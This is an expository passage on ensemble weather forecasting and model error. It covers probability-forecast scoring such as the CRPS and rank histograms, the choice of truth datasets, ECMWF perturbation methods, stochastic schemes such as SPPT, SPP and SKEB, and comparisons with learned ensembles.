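# Ensemble forecasting under model error, and whether machine learning can replace it

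## What makes a forecast uncertain and how a probability forecast is judged

Ensemble forecasting estimates how uncertain a forecast is. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and the resulting forecasts, called members, form an ensemble. The weather is fairly predictable when the members stay close together and less so when they scatter. The share of members that predict rain in London on Thursday estimates the chance of rain there. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts many national services use, has run an ensemble operationally since December 1992 (Gneiting, 2014, *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*).

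The model has usually been a physics model, which solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Running dozens of copies takes a lot of computing, and the members tend to differ too little when the model itself is wrong. Methods that learn from past data can instead estimate the uncertainty from a single forecast, generate the members with a learned model, or correct an existing ensemble using its past errors. People who defend the traditional practice often claim both that forecasters need an ensemble and that its members must come from a physics model, but one claim could be true without the other. Judging either claim requires knowing where forecast error comes from and what makes one probability forecast better than another.

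### Where the error comes from

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its state grow until they dominate. *Ensemble Forecasting* (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2007) shows this with two runs of ECMWF's model that started 12 hours apart. At first their weather maps are almost identical. After a week they differ clearly in some regions, and after two weeks they barely resemble each other. Over a winter of such pairs, the difference initially doubled about every two days. By day 20 it had almost stopped growing, and the paired forecasts were nearly as different as two states picked at random from the climate record.

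Forecasters never know the exact starting state of the atmosphere. A weather centre estimates it by combining recent observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, which fills in the places nobody measured. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis, and the gap between it and the true state is initial-condition error. A reanalysis, such as ECMWF's ERA5, is a long archive of past analyses from one fixed system. The other source of uncertainty is model error, which arises because the model differs from the real atmosphere. For instance, the model can only approximate a thundercloud smaller than its grid boxes.

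Sacco, Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Forecast Uncertainty Quantification*, give a compact way to write the two down. Let M be the model run forward over the forecast period, x the true starting state, a the analysis, and δ the accumulated effect of model error. The true later state is M(x) + δ and the forecast is M(a), so

forecast error = [M(x) − M(a)] + δ

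The bracketed term is the starting error carried forward by the model. Its size depends on the weather, because some situations amplify a small error quickly and others hardly at all. The second term also varies, because the model's approximations are less accurate in some weather than in others, and any error the model makes in the first hour grows through the same chaotic dynamics for the rest of the forecast.

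Forecast uncertainty can change within hours, as it did for Hurricane Katrina. In the ECMWF ensemble that started at midnight on 26 August 2005, the members sent the storm along widely different tracks. Leutbecher and Palmer report that in the next ensemble, twelve hours later, the tracks were much closer together, and Katrina's actual path was close to the most likely one. An average error for hurricane forecasts would have described neither ensemble well. Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995), in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell*, make the same point about a much simpler chaotic system, in which the average time an error takes to double need not be typical. Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, considers a forecast incomplete without an estimate of this state-dependent uncertainty.

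For the real atmosphere, nobody can say exactly how much of the forecast error comes from the starting state and how much from the model. One method, which goes back to Edward Lorenz in 1982, compares how fast successive forecasts drift apart with how fast they drift from what actually happens, and attributes the difference to the model. Using this method, Leutbecher and Palmer attributed a large part of the error to the starting state. But the analysis, which is the estimate of the starting state, contains a short model forecast, so a bad model also produces a bad starting state and the two sources can't really be separated. Models have improved, but Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applied the 1982 method to recent ECMWF forecasts and noted that considerable errors remain near the surface.

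### A small system where the truth is available

Researchers who want to separate the two errors often turn to Lorenz-96, a set of equations that Lorenz (2009), in *Predictability*, had first presented at an ECMWF workshop in the 1990s. It describes a ring of variables, loosely like weather at points around a circle of latitude:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

The product moves disturbances around the ring, the term −xᵢ damps them, and the constant F supplies energy. With eight variables and F = 8, the values Sacco and colleagues used, the system is chaotic. If the forecast model uses the same equation, it has no model error, and all of its forecast error comes from errors in the starting state.

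A two-scale version adds model error in a controlled way. Each slow variable Xₖ now has J fast, small-scale variables attached to it, as small clouds might be to a weather system:

dXₖ/dt = (Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂) Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + F − (hc/b) × (sum of the J fast variables of Xₖ)

Here h sets the strength of the coupling, while b and c set how much smaller and faster the fast variables are. The fast variables follow a similar equation, with a term that couples them to Xₖ. The experimenter runs the full system and treats it as the real world. The forecast model replaces the fast variables with a simple function of Xₖ; Sacco and colleagues used a straight-line formula in place of 256 of them. The model error is then known exactly, since *Stochastic parameterisation* (2024) and similar work can define it as the difference between the full and the reduced system.

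One time unit in the Lorenz '96 model corresponds to roughly five days of real weather, according to *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026). Thousands of forecasts take almost no computation, but the model is an easy test. Weather models already had between a million and a hundred million variables in 2007, so success with eight variables is weak evidence that a method would work on them.

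### What a good probability forecast looks like

A probability forecast for one quantity at one place, such as tomorrow's temperature in Paris, is a marginal distribution. A joint distribution covers several quantities or places together, and the marginals do not determine it. If an ensemble gives two neighbouring towns a 50 percent chance of rain each, half of the members might bring rain to both towns and the rest to neither, or every member might bring rain to exactly one. The chance that both towns get wet is 50 percent in the first case and zero in the second, which matters a good deal if the towns share a river. The measures below all deal with marginals, and joint distributions need separate scores.

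Gneiting states that a probability forecast of a single quantity should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that over many forecasts of a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, and it can be measured from the forecasts alone. A forecaster who issues the long-term climate average every day is calibrated but nearly useless. Always announcing a single temperature makes the forecast as sharp as possible, but it will usually be wrong.

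The rank histogram is one of several standard checks of calibration. Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and the thermometer later reads 13. The members divide the temperature scale into four slots, and the observation falls in the third. The histogram shows how often the observation falls in each slot over many forecasts. It should be flat if the observation behaves like one more member. A U shape means that the observation falls outside the ensemble too often, so the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members around their mean, is too small. This is called underdispersion. A lopsided histogram points to bias. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied a close relative of the rank histogram to IFS ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For land temperatures in 2022,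 the observation was above every member far more often than it was below every member.

Interval coverage is simpler still. A 90 percent interval should contain the truth 90 percent of the time, and a lower figure means overconfidence.

Forecasters also compare spread with error. In a calibrated ensemble of N members, the average squared error of the ensemble mean should equal the average variance of the members times (N + 1)/(N − 1). This factor accounts for the limited number of members and is about 1.04 for 50 members and 2 for three. The ratio of spread to error should be 1, but in the data of Wessel and colleagues it was only 0.65 to 0.7 for IFS ENS at short range, rising to about 0.88 at five days.

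A forecast can do well on all of these checks without helping anyone tell a risky day from a safe one. In a hypothetical place, half the days are calm, with a typical forecast error of 1 degree, and half are stormy, with a typical error of 3 degrees. A forecaster who always states a spread of 2.24 degrees matches the average squared error exactly. If the errors are bell-shaped, the 90 percent interval extends about 3.7 degrees either side of the forecast and contains the truth 89 percent of the time, close to the intended 90 percent. However, it contains the truth practically always on calm days and only 78 percent of the time on stormy days, so the forecast is overconfident on the stormy days, when somebody might need to act. Sacco and colleagues warn that a flat histogram can hide offsetting errors of this kind.

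The probability forecast that takes the least computing is a single forecast surrounded by its past errors for the same region and season. Leutbecher and Palmer point out that such a forecast always has the same spread, so it can't show which days are more uncertain than others. To test whether uncertainty depends on the state of the atmosphere, they sorted 89 ECMWF ensemble forecasts from early 2006, covering the large-scale flow over the northern mid-latitudes, into 20 groups by predicted spread and measured the error in each. Five days ahead, the typical error in the group with the largest spread was about 4.5 times that in the group with the smallest. Part of this difference arose because certain regions are always harder to forecast. With the regional differences removed, the ratio fell to about 2.7, so the predicted spread was still very useful for identifying risky days.

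Spread and error are best compared over groups of forecasts. Even for a perfect ensemble, the two are not very highly correlated across individual forecasts, because the truth may fall near the middle of a wide distribution by chance.

### One number for the whole distribution

To compare systems, forecasters usually use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures calibration and sharpness together. For every possible threshold, the CRPS takes the forecast probability that the value will be at or below it, subtracts 1 if the observation was at or below it and 0 if it wasn't, and squares the result. It then adds up these squares over all thresholds. A lower score is better. The score is in the units of the forecast quantity, and for a single forecast without spread it equals the absolute error. The CRPS is also a proper score, which means that no forecast distribution scores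 better on average than the true one.

For an ensemble there is an equivalent formula that is easier to work by hand:

CRPS = (mean distance from member to observation) − ½ × (mean distance between members)

If the ensemble members are 10, 12 and 14 degrees and the observation is 13, the distances to the observation are 3, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.667. The second term is half the mean distance between members, taken over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Those nine distances add up to 16, so the term is 0.889. The CRPS is 1.667 − 0.889 = 0.778 degrees.

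The self-pairs are always zero, so they lower the second term, which is the credit an ensemble gets for its spread. The score therefore penalizes a small ensemble too little for being too narrow. For bell-shaped forecasts centred in the right place, the three-member ensemble with the best expected CRPS has only 53 percent of the correct spread, compared with 96 percent for 50 members. Training a model on this score with only a few members therefore trains it to be overconfident.

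The fair CRPS leaves out the self-pairs. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the adjusted CRPS. In the example, six pairs remain and half their mean distance is 1.333, so the score is 1.667 − 1.333 = 0.333. This estimates the score for an unlimited number of members from the same distribution, which removes the penalty for having only three.

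The fair CRPS is fair only if the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution. Roberts shows that a correction method that adjusts each member using the others breaks this condition, and minimising the fair score can then produce ensembles that are too wide. There are also reasons to keep the ordinary CRPS, which penalises small ensembles. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on a learned ensemble from Google DeepMind, reports the ordinary CRPS because the system starts its members from a limited stock of perturbed analyses and has to reuse them for a larger ensemble, whereas the fair formula would assume fresh starting points. A fair CRPS from one paper is not comparable with an ordinary CRPS from another, especially for small ensembles.

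### What counts as the truth

Each of these measures requires an observation. In Lorenz-96, the experimenter can read it directly from the simulation. For the real atmosphere, it usually comes from either an analysis or weather stations. An analysis covers the whole globe on a regular grid, but it incorporates a model forecast and therefore some of that model's biases. A learned model that trains on the analysis picks up those biases too.

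Soon after a forecast starts, its error is highly correlated with the error of the analysis, so the difference between forecast and analysis understates the forecast's error. Sacco and colleagues could measure this effect because they had both the analyses and the true states. When a network learned its uncertainty from analyses, its 90 percent intervals contained the truth only 63 percent of the time. When the same network learned from the true states, coverage rose to 87 percent.

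The choice of which dataset to treat as the truth can also reverse a ranking. Wessel and colleagues compared IFS ENS with two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), on record-breaking heat in 2022. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Three days ahead, with ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, WeatherNext 2 improved on IFS ENS by 24 percent and WeatherGen by 21 percent. With ERA5 as the truth, IFS ENS beat both. An older version of GenCast, trained on ERA5 alone and tested on 2020, clearly beat IFS ENS when ERA5 was the truth but came last when the operational analysis was.

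The two datasets differ on which cases broke records. ERA5 contains about 623,000 record-breaking cases for that year and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. The operational analysis has a finer grid and resolves temperature differences in mountains that ERA5 smooths away. A learned model tuned to the operational analysis reproduces those differences, which count as hits when the model is scored against that analysis and as false alarms when it is scored against ERA5.

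Wessel and colleagues reasonably consider the operational analysis more reliable because it uses a newer model and additional observations. But the two winning systems were tuned on that dataset, so the comparison with 5,778 weather stations deserves more weight. In that comparison, the learned ensembles again did better three days before the event, by 10 and 7 percent, though the margin was less than half as large.

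Checking forecasts against station readings has its own problems. A thermometer measures one spot and a model predicts values on a grid, so evaluators have to interpolate the forecast and adjust for differences in height. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, found that taking the nearest grid point instead of interpolating gave worse results, especially for coarser forecasts. Wind readings are so noisy that they mask much of the difference between a good forecast and a mediocre one. Station readings are also not fully independent of the analyses. Both ERA5 and the operational analysis take in the station data that Wessel and colleagues used. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) presents stations as a check independent of reanalysis, but it screens out suspicious readings by comparing them with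 ERA5.

Still, scoring a forecast against station readings can reveal an improvement that scoring it against an analysis would hide. Rasp and colleagues trained part of WeatherNext 3, the successor to WeatherNext 2, directly on station readings and tested it on stations left out of the training. At short range, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40 percent lower than that of IFS ENS. If such a forecast corrects a bias in the analysis, scoring it against that analysis would count the correction as an error.

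## The case for running many physics-based forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know the exact starting state still knows that some states are more likely than others. If the laws of motion are fixed, each possible starting state leads to one state at any later time, so the starting probabilities determine all later ones. The American meteorologist Edward Epstein described forecasting this way in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969) and regarded the usual single forecast as a very rough approximation to the full answer. Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, traces doubts about single forecasts back to Eric Eady in the early 1950s, when computer forecasting had only just begun to succeed.

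### Why forecasters sample

The Liouville equation describes how the probabilities move:

∂ρ/∂t + Σₖ ∂(ρ ẋₖ)/∂xₖ = 0

Here ρ is the probability density of each possible state of the atmosphere, ẋₖ is the rate at which the k-th variable changes in that state, and the sum covers every variable. Ehrendorfer, in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*, compares the equation to conservation of mass. Possible states move but none appear or disappear, so the density at a point changes only when the probability flowing in differs from the probability flowing out.

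One of Ehrendorfer's examples has a single variable that follows dx/dt = x − x³. It settles at +1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below. Suppose the best estimate of the starting value is 0.1, with a bell-shaped error whose standard deviation is also 0.1. The variable then has about an 84 percent chance of settling at +1 and a 16 percent chance of settling at −1. A single forecast from 0.1 goes to +1 and doesn't show that −1 is possible. If the best estimate is 0.05 instead, the chance of −1 nearly doubles to 31 percent, but the single forecast still goes to +1.

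The equation is easy to solve for one variable. For 100 variables, a table with only ten values of each would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and Leutbecher and Palmer consider a numerical solution impractical even at that size. Weather models have millions of variables. Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, describes Epstein's shortcut of computing the means, variances and covariances directly instead of the whole distribution. But a million variables have about 500 billion variances and covariances. Because the weather equations multiply variables together, the equations for the variances and covariances also depend on more complicated statistics.

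The forecaster can avoid all this by sampling, which means drawing starting states at random from the distribution, running the model from each and counting the outcomes. In the example, 50 draws would put about 42 members at +1, and the estimated probability would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. That error depends on the number of members and not on the number of variables, so the method still works for a full weather model. In 1974 Cecil Leith studied how good forecasts from such samples could be in theory, and Leutbecher and Palmer call sampling the only feasible way to estimate the distribution. The argument so far requires a model that turns each starting state into a later one, but the model doesn't have to solve physical equations.

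### How ensembles came into daily use

In November 1985, the UK Met Office began using an ensemble to produce probability forecasts for the month ahead. Palmer, who worked on the system, believes it was the first real-time system of its kind (Palmer 2018, *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*). Its seven members started from successive analyses 12 hours apart. The method suited monthly forecasters because they already worked with probabilities.

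Ensembles met more resistance for forecasts of the next ten days or so. Single forecasts were useful on average in this range, and critics argued that the computing time should go into a better model, which would eventually eliminate the occasional bad failure. Palmer replies that the average hides large differences between days. In Ehrendorfer's example, a small error grows at the rate 1 − 3x², so it grows when x is near 0 and shrinks when x is near +1 or −1. A better model would still reproduce that instability.

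Palmer's real-world example is the storm of October 1987, which British forecasters failed to predict. Nobody would have known to expect hurricane-force gusts in southern England from a warning that the latest forecast was probably unreliable, but some members of a reliable ensemble could have predicted the storm. This counts against a method that predicts only the size of the forecast error, though not necessarily against one that predicts a whole distribution of wind speeds.

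ECMWF completed its first operational ensemble run on 24 November 1992, according to *Twenty-five years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*, though Gneiting gives a December start. The system ran three times a week, with 33 members and a resolution of about 200 km. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) introduced an ensemble at about the same time, and ECMWF notes that Canada followed in 1995.

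ECMWF now runs its model 51 times. One run, the control forecast, starts from its best analysis, and the other 50 start from perturbed versions of that analysis. For decades ECMWF also issued a separate single forecast at higher resolution. It dropped that forecast's name in May 2026, and its *Forecaster User Guide* now lists it as the ensemble's control forecast.

### Choosing the starting states

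The sampling argument assumes that forecasters can draw starting states from the right distribution, which is difficult. Adding random noise to the analysis doesn't work. Palmer recalls that when Tony Hollingsworth, ECMWF's head of research, tried this, the noise died away because the model smoothed out small, disorganised disturbances. Real analysis errors grow, so the perturbations need to include growing patterns.

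NCEP's original method, called breeding, finds these patterns by running the forecast model repeatedly. The forecaster adds a random perturbation to the analysis, runs the model for 6 to 24 hours from both the original and the perturbed state, and takes the difference between the two runs. The forecaster then shrinks this difference to the size of a typical analysis error, adds it to the next analysis and repeats the process. After several rounds, fast-growing patterns dominate the difference, which meteorologists call a bred vector. Separate cycles that begin with different random perturbations supply different ensemble members. Breeding requires only the forecast model. Palmer objects that it shrinks errors of every scale by the same factor, whereas real observations correct large-scale errors well and leave very small ones almost unchanged.

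ECMWF instead calculates which perturbations will grow most over the next 48 hours. For small perturbations the model acts approximately like a matrix M, so a perturbation v at the start becomes Mv two days later. The calculation looks for the v with the largest growth factor

σ = ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖

where the double bars measure the size of a perturbation in terms of its energy. This v is the leading singular vector. The next one has the largest growth factor among perturbations at right angles to the first, and so on. M is far too large to write down, so the computer runs a simplified linear model forwards for 48 hours and its counterpart, the adjoint model, backwards, and repeats the pair until the fastest-growing patterns emerge.

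In the version Leutbecher and Palmer describe, ECMWF took 50 new singular vectors for each hemisphere, plus 50 from two days earlier that had been growing since, and combined them with random weights. It added each combination to the analysis for one forecast and subtracted it for another. These perturbations cover only the directions in which errors grow fastest, on the assumption that the others hardly matter, so they are not a random sample of analysis errors. ECMWF also chose their size by trial, so that the ensemble had adequate spread.

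A third method, the ensemble of data assimilations, comes closer to sampling the analysis error itself. ECMWF runs several copies of data assimilation, the procedure that produces the analysis, in parallel and adds different random errors to the observations and sea temperatures in each. The differences between the resulting analyses indicate how wrong the analysis might be. ECMWF (2013) describes a system with ten copies, which had supplied part of the starting perturbations since June 2010.

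Combining those differences with the control analysis can produce physically unrealistic states. If the copies place a tropical cyclone in different positions, a member may start with a cyclone that has two centres, as happened with Cyclone Freddy in February 2023. ECMWF now avoids this by aligning only the large-scale fields with the control, according to its *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*.

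Tests in idealised systems without model error give some support to sampling the analysis error directly. In one that Leutbecher and Palmer cite, an ensemble that did so was better calibrated than ensembles that used bred or singular vectors, though the difference was fairly marginal by day five. In practice, ECMWF has still needed singular vectors. Palmer reports that when Simon Lang of ECMWF removed them in a 2017 test, the ensemble had far too little spread, even with the data assimilations still in place. Either the data assimilations understated the analysis error, or the singular vectors were making up for some other missing error. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* still includes singular vectors in 2026, and the learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, uses them too. It replaces the physics model with a learned one in the forecast but, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, perturbs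 its starting states in the same way as the physics-based ensemble.

### What averaging gains and loses

The simplest use of an ensemble is to average its members. Leutbecher and Palmer explain that the ensemble mean generally has a smaller error than the control forecast because averaging filters out unpredictable detail. (In other fields, "ensemble" often means a combination of forecasts from separate models. *Forecast combinations*, by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), reviews these methods.)

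For example, suppose the errors in the forecast positions of weather systems have a standard deviation of 300 km. For a wave 8,000 km long, the members nearly agree, and their average keeps 97 percent of the wave's height. For a wave 1,000 km long, peaks in some members cancel troughs in others, and the average keeps only 17 percent. This cancellation lowers the error, because a single run that misplaces a small storm is wrong both where it predicts the storm and where the storm occurs.

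The gain from averaging can be calculated if the truth behaves like one more member. Let σ² now be the variance of the distribution that the members and the truth share. A single member has an average squared error of 2σ², because it and the truth each lie an average squared distance of σ² from the centre of the distribution. The mean of N members has an average squared error of (1 + 1/N)σ², which is 1.125σ² for eight members and 1.02σ² for 50. The root-mean-square error of a 50-member mean is therefore about 29 percent lower than that of one member.

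The control forecast starts from the best estimate of the initial state, so at first it is more accurate than a random member. For the first day or two, large-scale errors grow roughly in proportion to their starting size, so each pair of added and subtracted perturbations cancels and the ensemble mean is almost the same as the control. A single run at higher resolution tends to be more accurate than the mean during this period. The mean does better later, when the perturbations no longer cancel and the control is hardly more accurate than any other member.

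However, averaging also removes extremes, and Palmer points out that these are the events people need to be warned about. In Ehrendorfer's example, the mean ends up near 0.68, a value at which the variable never settles. A smaller error in the mean is weak evidence that the spread is informative, because smoothing a single forecast can also lower its error.

### What the full set of members adds

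The stronger argument is for keeping all the members. Their spread varies with the weather, and in the ECMWF forecasts from 2006 it could identify risky days. Each member is also a complete forecast, in which the temperature, wind and rain at different places and times are consistent with one another. An electricity company concerned about cold, windless evenings across several countries can therefore count the members in which all of those conditions occur together, which it could not do with separate probabilities for each place. It can also run its own demand model on every member to get a distribution of demand. Leutbecher and Palmer expected such uses to provide the best examples of an ensemble's value.

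Physical equations also still apply in situations missing from the records. Estimating today's uncertainty from past errors requires past days that resemble today, and Leutbecher and Palmer expected there to be too few of them. A physics model can produce a storm worse than any in the archive because it doesn't need a similar past storm. This is the argument for ensembles that most directly favours physics-based members over learned ones, since a learned model depends on its training data. The argument is theoretical, though, and learned ensembles did well against station readings even for record-breaking heat.

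Ensemble forecasting gave a useful early warning of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in October 2012. ECMWF (2013) reports that 9.5 days before landfall, and two days before Sandy formed, its ensemble gave a 25 percent chance of a severe windstorm in the north-eastern United States. The storm's path later depended on whether a trough in the high-level winds would catch it and pull it towards the coast. In the forecast from 25 October, the trough caught the storm too late in one member, and in another the storm escaped. Forecasters could therefore see how the disaster might or might not happen. One success can't show that 25 percent was the right probability, because if it was, three in four such warnings should be followed by no such storm.

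It takes many forecasts to judge whether ensembles lead to better decisions. Leutbecher and Palmer use a simple model in which protection against bad weather costs C, and a user without protection loses L if the bad weather comes. If bad weather has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average, so the user should pay for protection when p is greater than C/L. Suppose protection costs €10, the loss is €100, and each of ten days has a 20 percent chance of rain. Protecting every day costs €100. A user who trusts a single run that predicts ten dry days buys no protection and loses €200 on average.

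They applied this model to six-day forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day, across Europe from August to October 2005. On their scale, perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and decisions based only on how often it usually rains have a value of 0. The ensemble had more value than the control forecast at every ratio of cost to loss, and substantially more over most of the range. The control had no value for users with a very low or very high ratio.

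This comparison favors the ensemble because the control provided only yes-or-no forecasts. Probabilities could also have been estimated from a single forecast and its past errors, but the test didn't include that method. The result is good evidence that probabilities are more useful than yes-or-no forecasts, though it doesn't show how much of the benefit required 51 runs.

### When a count of members is a probability

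NCEP treats every member as equally likely before the event. The share of members with rain equals the probability of rain only if the real weather also behaves like one more member. Leutbecher and Palmer call an ensemble perfect if the members and the true state are independent draws from the same distribution. With a perfect 50-member ensemble, the true state should fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 cases out of 51, or about 4 percent of the time.

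This condition holds if the model is perfect and the starting states come from the right distribution. Small departures from either can change the forecast probabilities a lot. In Ehrendorfer's example, the true chance of ending at −1 was 16 percent. If the forecaster's model has a small constant error, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + 0.05, the boundary between the two outcomes moves from 0 to about −0.05, and the ensemble gives −1 only a 7 percent chance. If the model is right but the forecaster assumes a starting error half its real size, the ensemble gives −1 a 2 percent chance. Running 5,000 members instead of 50 would reduce the sampling error in these estimates but would not bring them closer to 16 percent.

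Nobody can specify the starting distribution exactly for the real atmosphere. Leutbecher and Palmer cite a study which found that errors in winds estimated from satellite images were correlated over distances up to about 800 km. Assimilation systems at the time mostly ignored such correlations, which distorted their estimates of how uncertain the analysis was.

In the 2006 forecasts, the ECMWF ensemble came fairly close to meeting the condition from five to ten days ahead, when its spread matched the typical error well. The match was worse at two days, when the error was smaller than the spread if the spread was large, and larger if the spread was small. ECMWF had tuned the size of the perturbations to give adequate spread, so the agreement at five to ten days is only weak evidence that it had sampled the starting states correctly.

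## How model error distorts an ensemble and how forecasters represent it

Every member of an ensemble such as ECMWF's runs the same model, so all the members share that model's errors. Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and the model is always 1 degree too cold. Without the bias, they would have forecast 11, 13 and 15. The bias lowers the ensemble mean by 1 degree but doesn't change the spread, so nobody could detect it from the members alone.

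Other model errors change from day to day. A model might produce too much cloud over France on Monday and too little on Tuesday, with much the same error in every member. An ensemble that perturbs only the starting state also leaves out this uncertainty, so its spread will be too small even if its starting states come from the right distribution.

### A 90 percent interval that covers 70 percent

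Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 2 degrees, which is correct for the starting error alone. The model adds an independent random error with a variance of 5, and observations are on average 1 degree warmer than the forecast. Variances of independent errors add, so the actual error has a variance of 2² + 5 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3 degrees, around a mean of 1 degree.

If the errors are bell-shaped, a forecaster who trusts the ensemble will draw the 90 percent interval 1.645 × 2 = 3.29 degrees either side of the mean. The share of observations that fall inside it is

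Φ((3.29 − 1)/3) − Φ((−3.29 − 1)/3) = 0.78 − 0.08 = 0.70

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. The interval misses 30 percent of outcomes instead of 10 percent, and about three quarters of the misses are on the warm side.

Removing the bias alone raises the coverage only to 73 percent. Increasing the spread to 3 degrees without removing the bias raises it to 88 percent. A spread of 3.16 degrees, the root-mean-square error with the bias included, gives the intended 90 percent coverage, but the observation then lies above the interval about four times as often as below it. Forecasters who add spread until the coverage looks right can therefore hide a bias they should have corrected.

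### Random changes to the model's physics

Palmer recalls that ECMWF's researchers realised very early that perturbing the starting state would not be enough. They could have enlarged the singular vectors until the spread was right at day seven, but the ensemble would then have been overdispersive (too widely spread) in the first few days. Model error builds up during the forecast, so the correction has to be applied during the forecast too. ECMWF began perturbing the model itself in October 1998 (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2016, *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF*).

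The perturbations act on the model's parametrizations. These are approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes that are too small or too complicated for the model to calculate directly. Each one gives a tendency, the rate at which a process changes the temperature, humidity or wind in a grid box. ECMWF's first scheme, now called stochastically perturbed parametrization tendencies (SPPT), adds up the tendencies from all the processes and multiplies the total by a random factor:

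p = (1 + μr) × p₀

Here p₀ is the total tendency, p is the perturbed one, and r is a random number that varies smoothly over the globe and through time. The factor μ is 1 in most of the lower atmosphere and falls to 0 near the ground and in the stratosphere. If the parametrizations would warm the air by 2 degrees a day, and μ is 1 and r is 0.5, they warm it by 3 degrees a day in that member. ECMWF limits r to between −1 and 1, so the perturbation never turns warming into cooling.

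In the version that ECMWF used from 2010, r was the sum of three random patterns. The strongest had a standard deviation of 0.52 and kept roughly the same value over 500 km and six hours. The weakest had a standard deviation of 0.06 and did so over 2,000 km and 30 days. This smoothness matters because independent noise in neighbouring grid boxes would mostly cancel out. *Stochastic Parameterization* (Berner, Achatz and colleagues, 2015), a review of such schemes, describes the smoothness as essential to SPPT's success.

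SPPT is meant to represent the error in the parametrized physics as a whole, assuming that the error is proportional to the total tendency. Palmer developed it with his colleague Martin Miller, who disliked perturbing individual parameters and thought the physics had to be treated as a whole. Errors in different parametrizations often offset one another, and multiplying the total tendency preserves that balance. The scheme takes less than 2 percent of the model's running time.

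The assumption of proportionality is doubtful. Researchers had compared it with detailed simulations averaged onto a coarser grid, but *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations* (2019) points out that an influential early comparison never established whether the relationship was linear. Leutbecher and colleagues raise several other objections. SPPT gives cooling under a clear night sky the same percentage uncertainty as heating in a thunderstorm, although the cooling is much easier to calculate. Where strong heating from one process cancels strong cooling from another, the total is zero and so is the perturbation, even if both estimates are wrong. SPPT also can't move heating to a different height in a column of air, only strengthen or weaken it.

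SPPT also changes the moisture in a column of air without changing the rain or evaporation to match. In long simulations with one climate model, SPPT increased the global imbalance between rain and evaporation from 0.016 to 0.16 mm a day. ECMWF introduced a correction in November 2016 that restored the global totals, but the budgets of individual columns still didn't balance.

Its successor, stochastically perturbed parametrizations (SPP), puts the randomness inside the formulas. Each uncertain quantity has its own probability distribution and its own random pattern. For many quantities, the scheme can be written as

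ξ = ξ₀ × e^ψ

where ξ₀ is the usual value and ψ is a bell-shaped random number that varies smoothly in space and time. A ψ of 0.4 raises the quantity by about half. One such quantity is the rate at which a rising cloud draws in the air around it. A cloud that draws in more dry air tends to stop rising sooner, so this perturbation can change the height of the heating as well as its strength.

SPP is meant to represent uncertainty in specific physical quantities. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues report in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* that the version ECMWF introduced in 2024 perturbs 27 quantities chosen by the scientists who develop the parametrizations. The model calculates rain, evaporation and heating from the same perturbed values, so the budgets still balance.

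In *Exploring the conservation properties of perturbed forecasts from the IFS ensemble*, Lock, Bechtold and colleagues checked the moisture and energy budgets of 20 perturbed forecasts with identical starting states. With SPP, the budgets balanced about as well as in the unperturbed model. With SPPT, the average imbalance was at least ten times larger, and in places the missing or surplus water nearly equalled the rainfall. All the forecasts started on one day, but more dates would probably not change the result because the imbalance follows from how SPPT works.

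SPP can't represent a process that the parametrizations leave out or describe with the wrong kind of formula. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) makes this objection and proposes adding separate random perturbations whose size depends on the physical tendencies.

### Returning lost energy to the wind

Weather models also lose some of the energy of motions near the size of a grid box. In the real atmosphere, part of that energy feeds back into larger motions. Stochastic kinetic energy backscatter (SKEB) is meant to represent this missing transfer by adding random changes to the wind:

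∂Ψ/∂t = √(bD) × F

Ψ describes the rotating part of the wind, D is the estimated energy available at scales the model can't resolve, b is the fraction of that energy to return, and F is a random pattern that changes over time. The perturbations are therefore largest where the model loses the most energy.

ECMWF added SKEB to its ensemble in November 2010. At first it estimated D from mountain waves, numerical smoothing and deep convection, but by 2016 only deep convection remained. The mountain term had produced too much spread near the Andes, and the smoothing term didn't suit the model's new grid. A finer grid should also reduce the need for backscatter, because the model calculates more of the energy transfer itself. Other forecasters still use SKEB. *CW3E's West-WRF 200-member Ensemble* (2024) describes a regional ensemble that applies it to every member, with a different random sequence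 for each.

### What the schemes add in controlled tests

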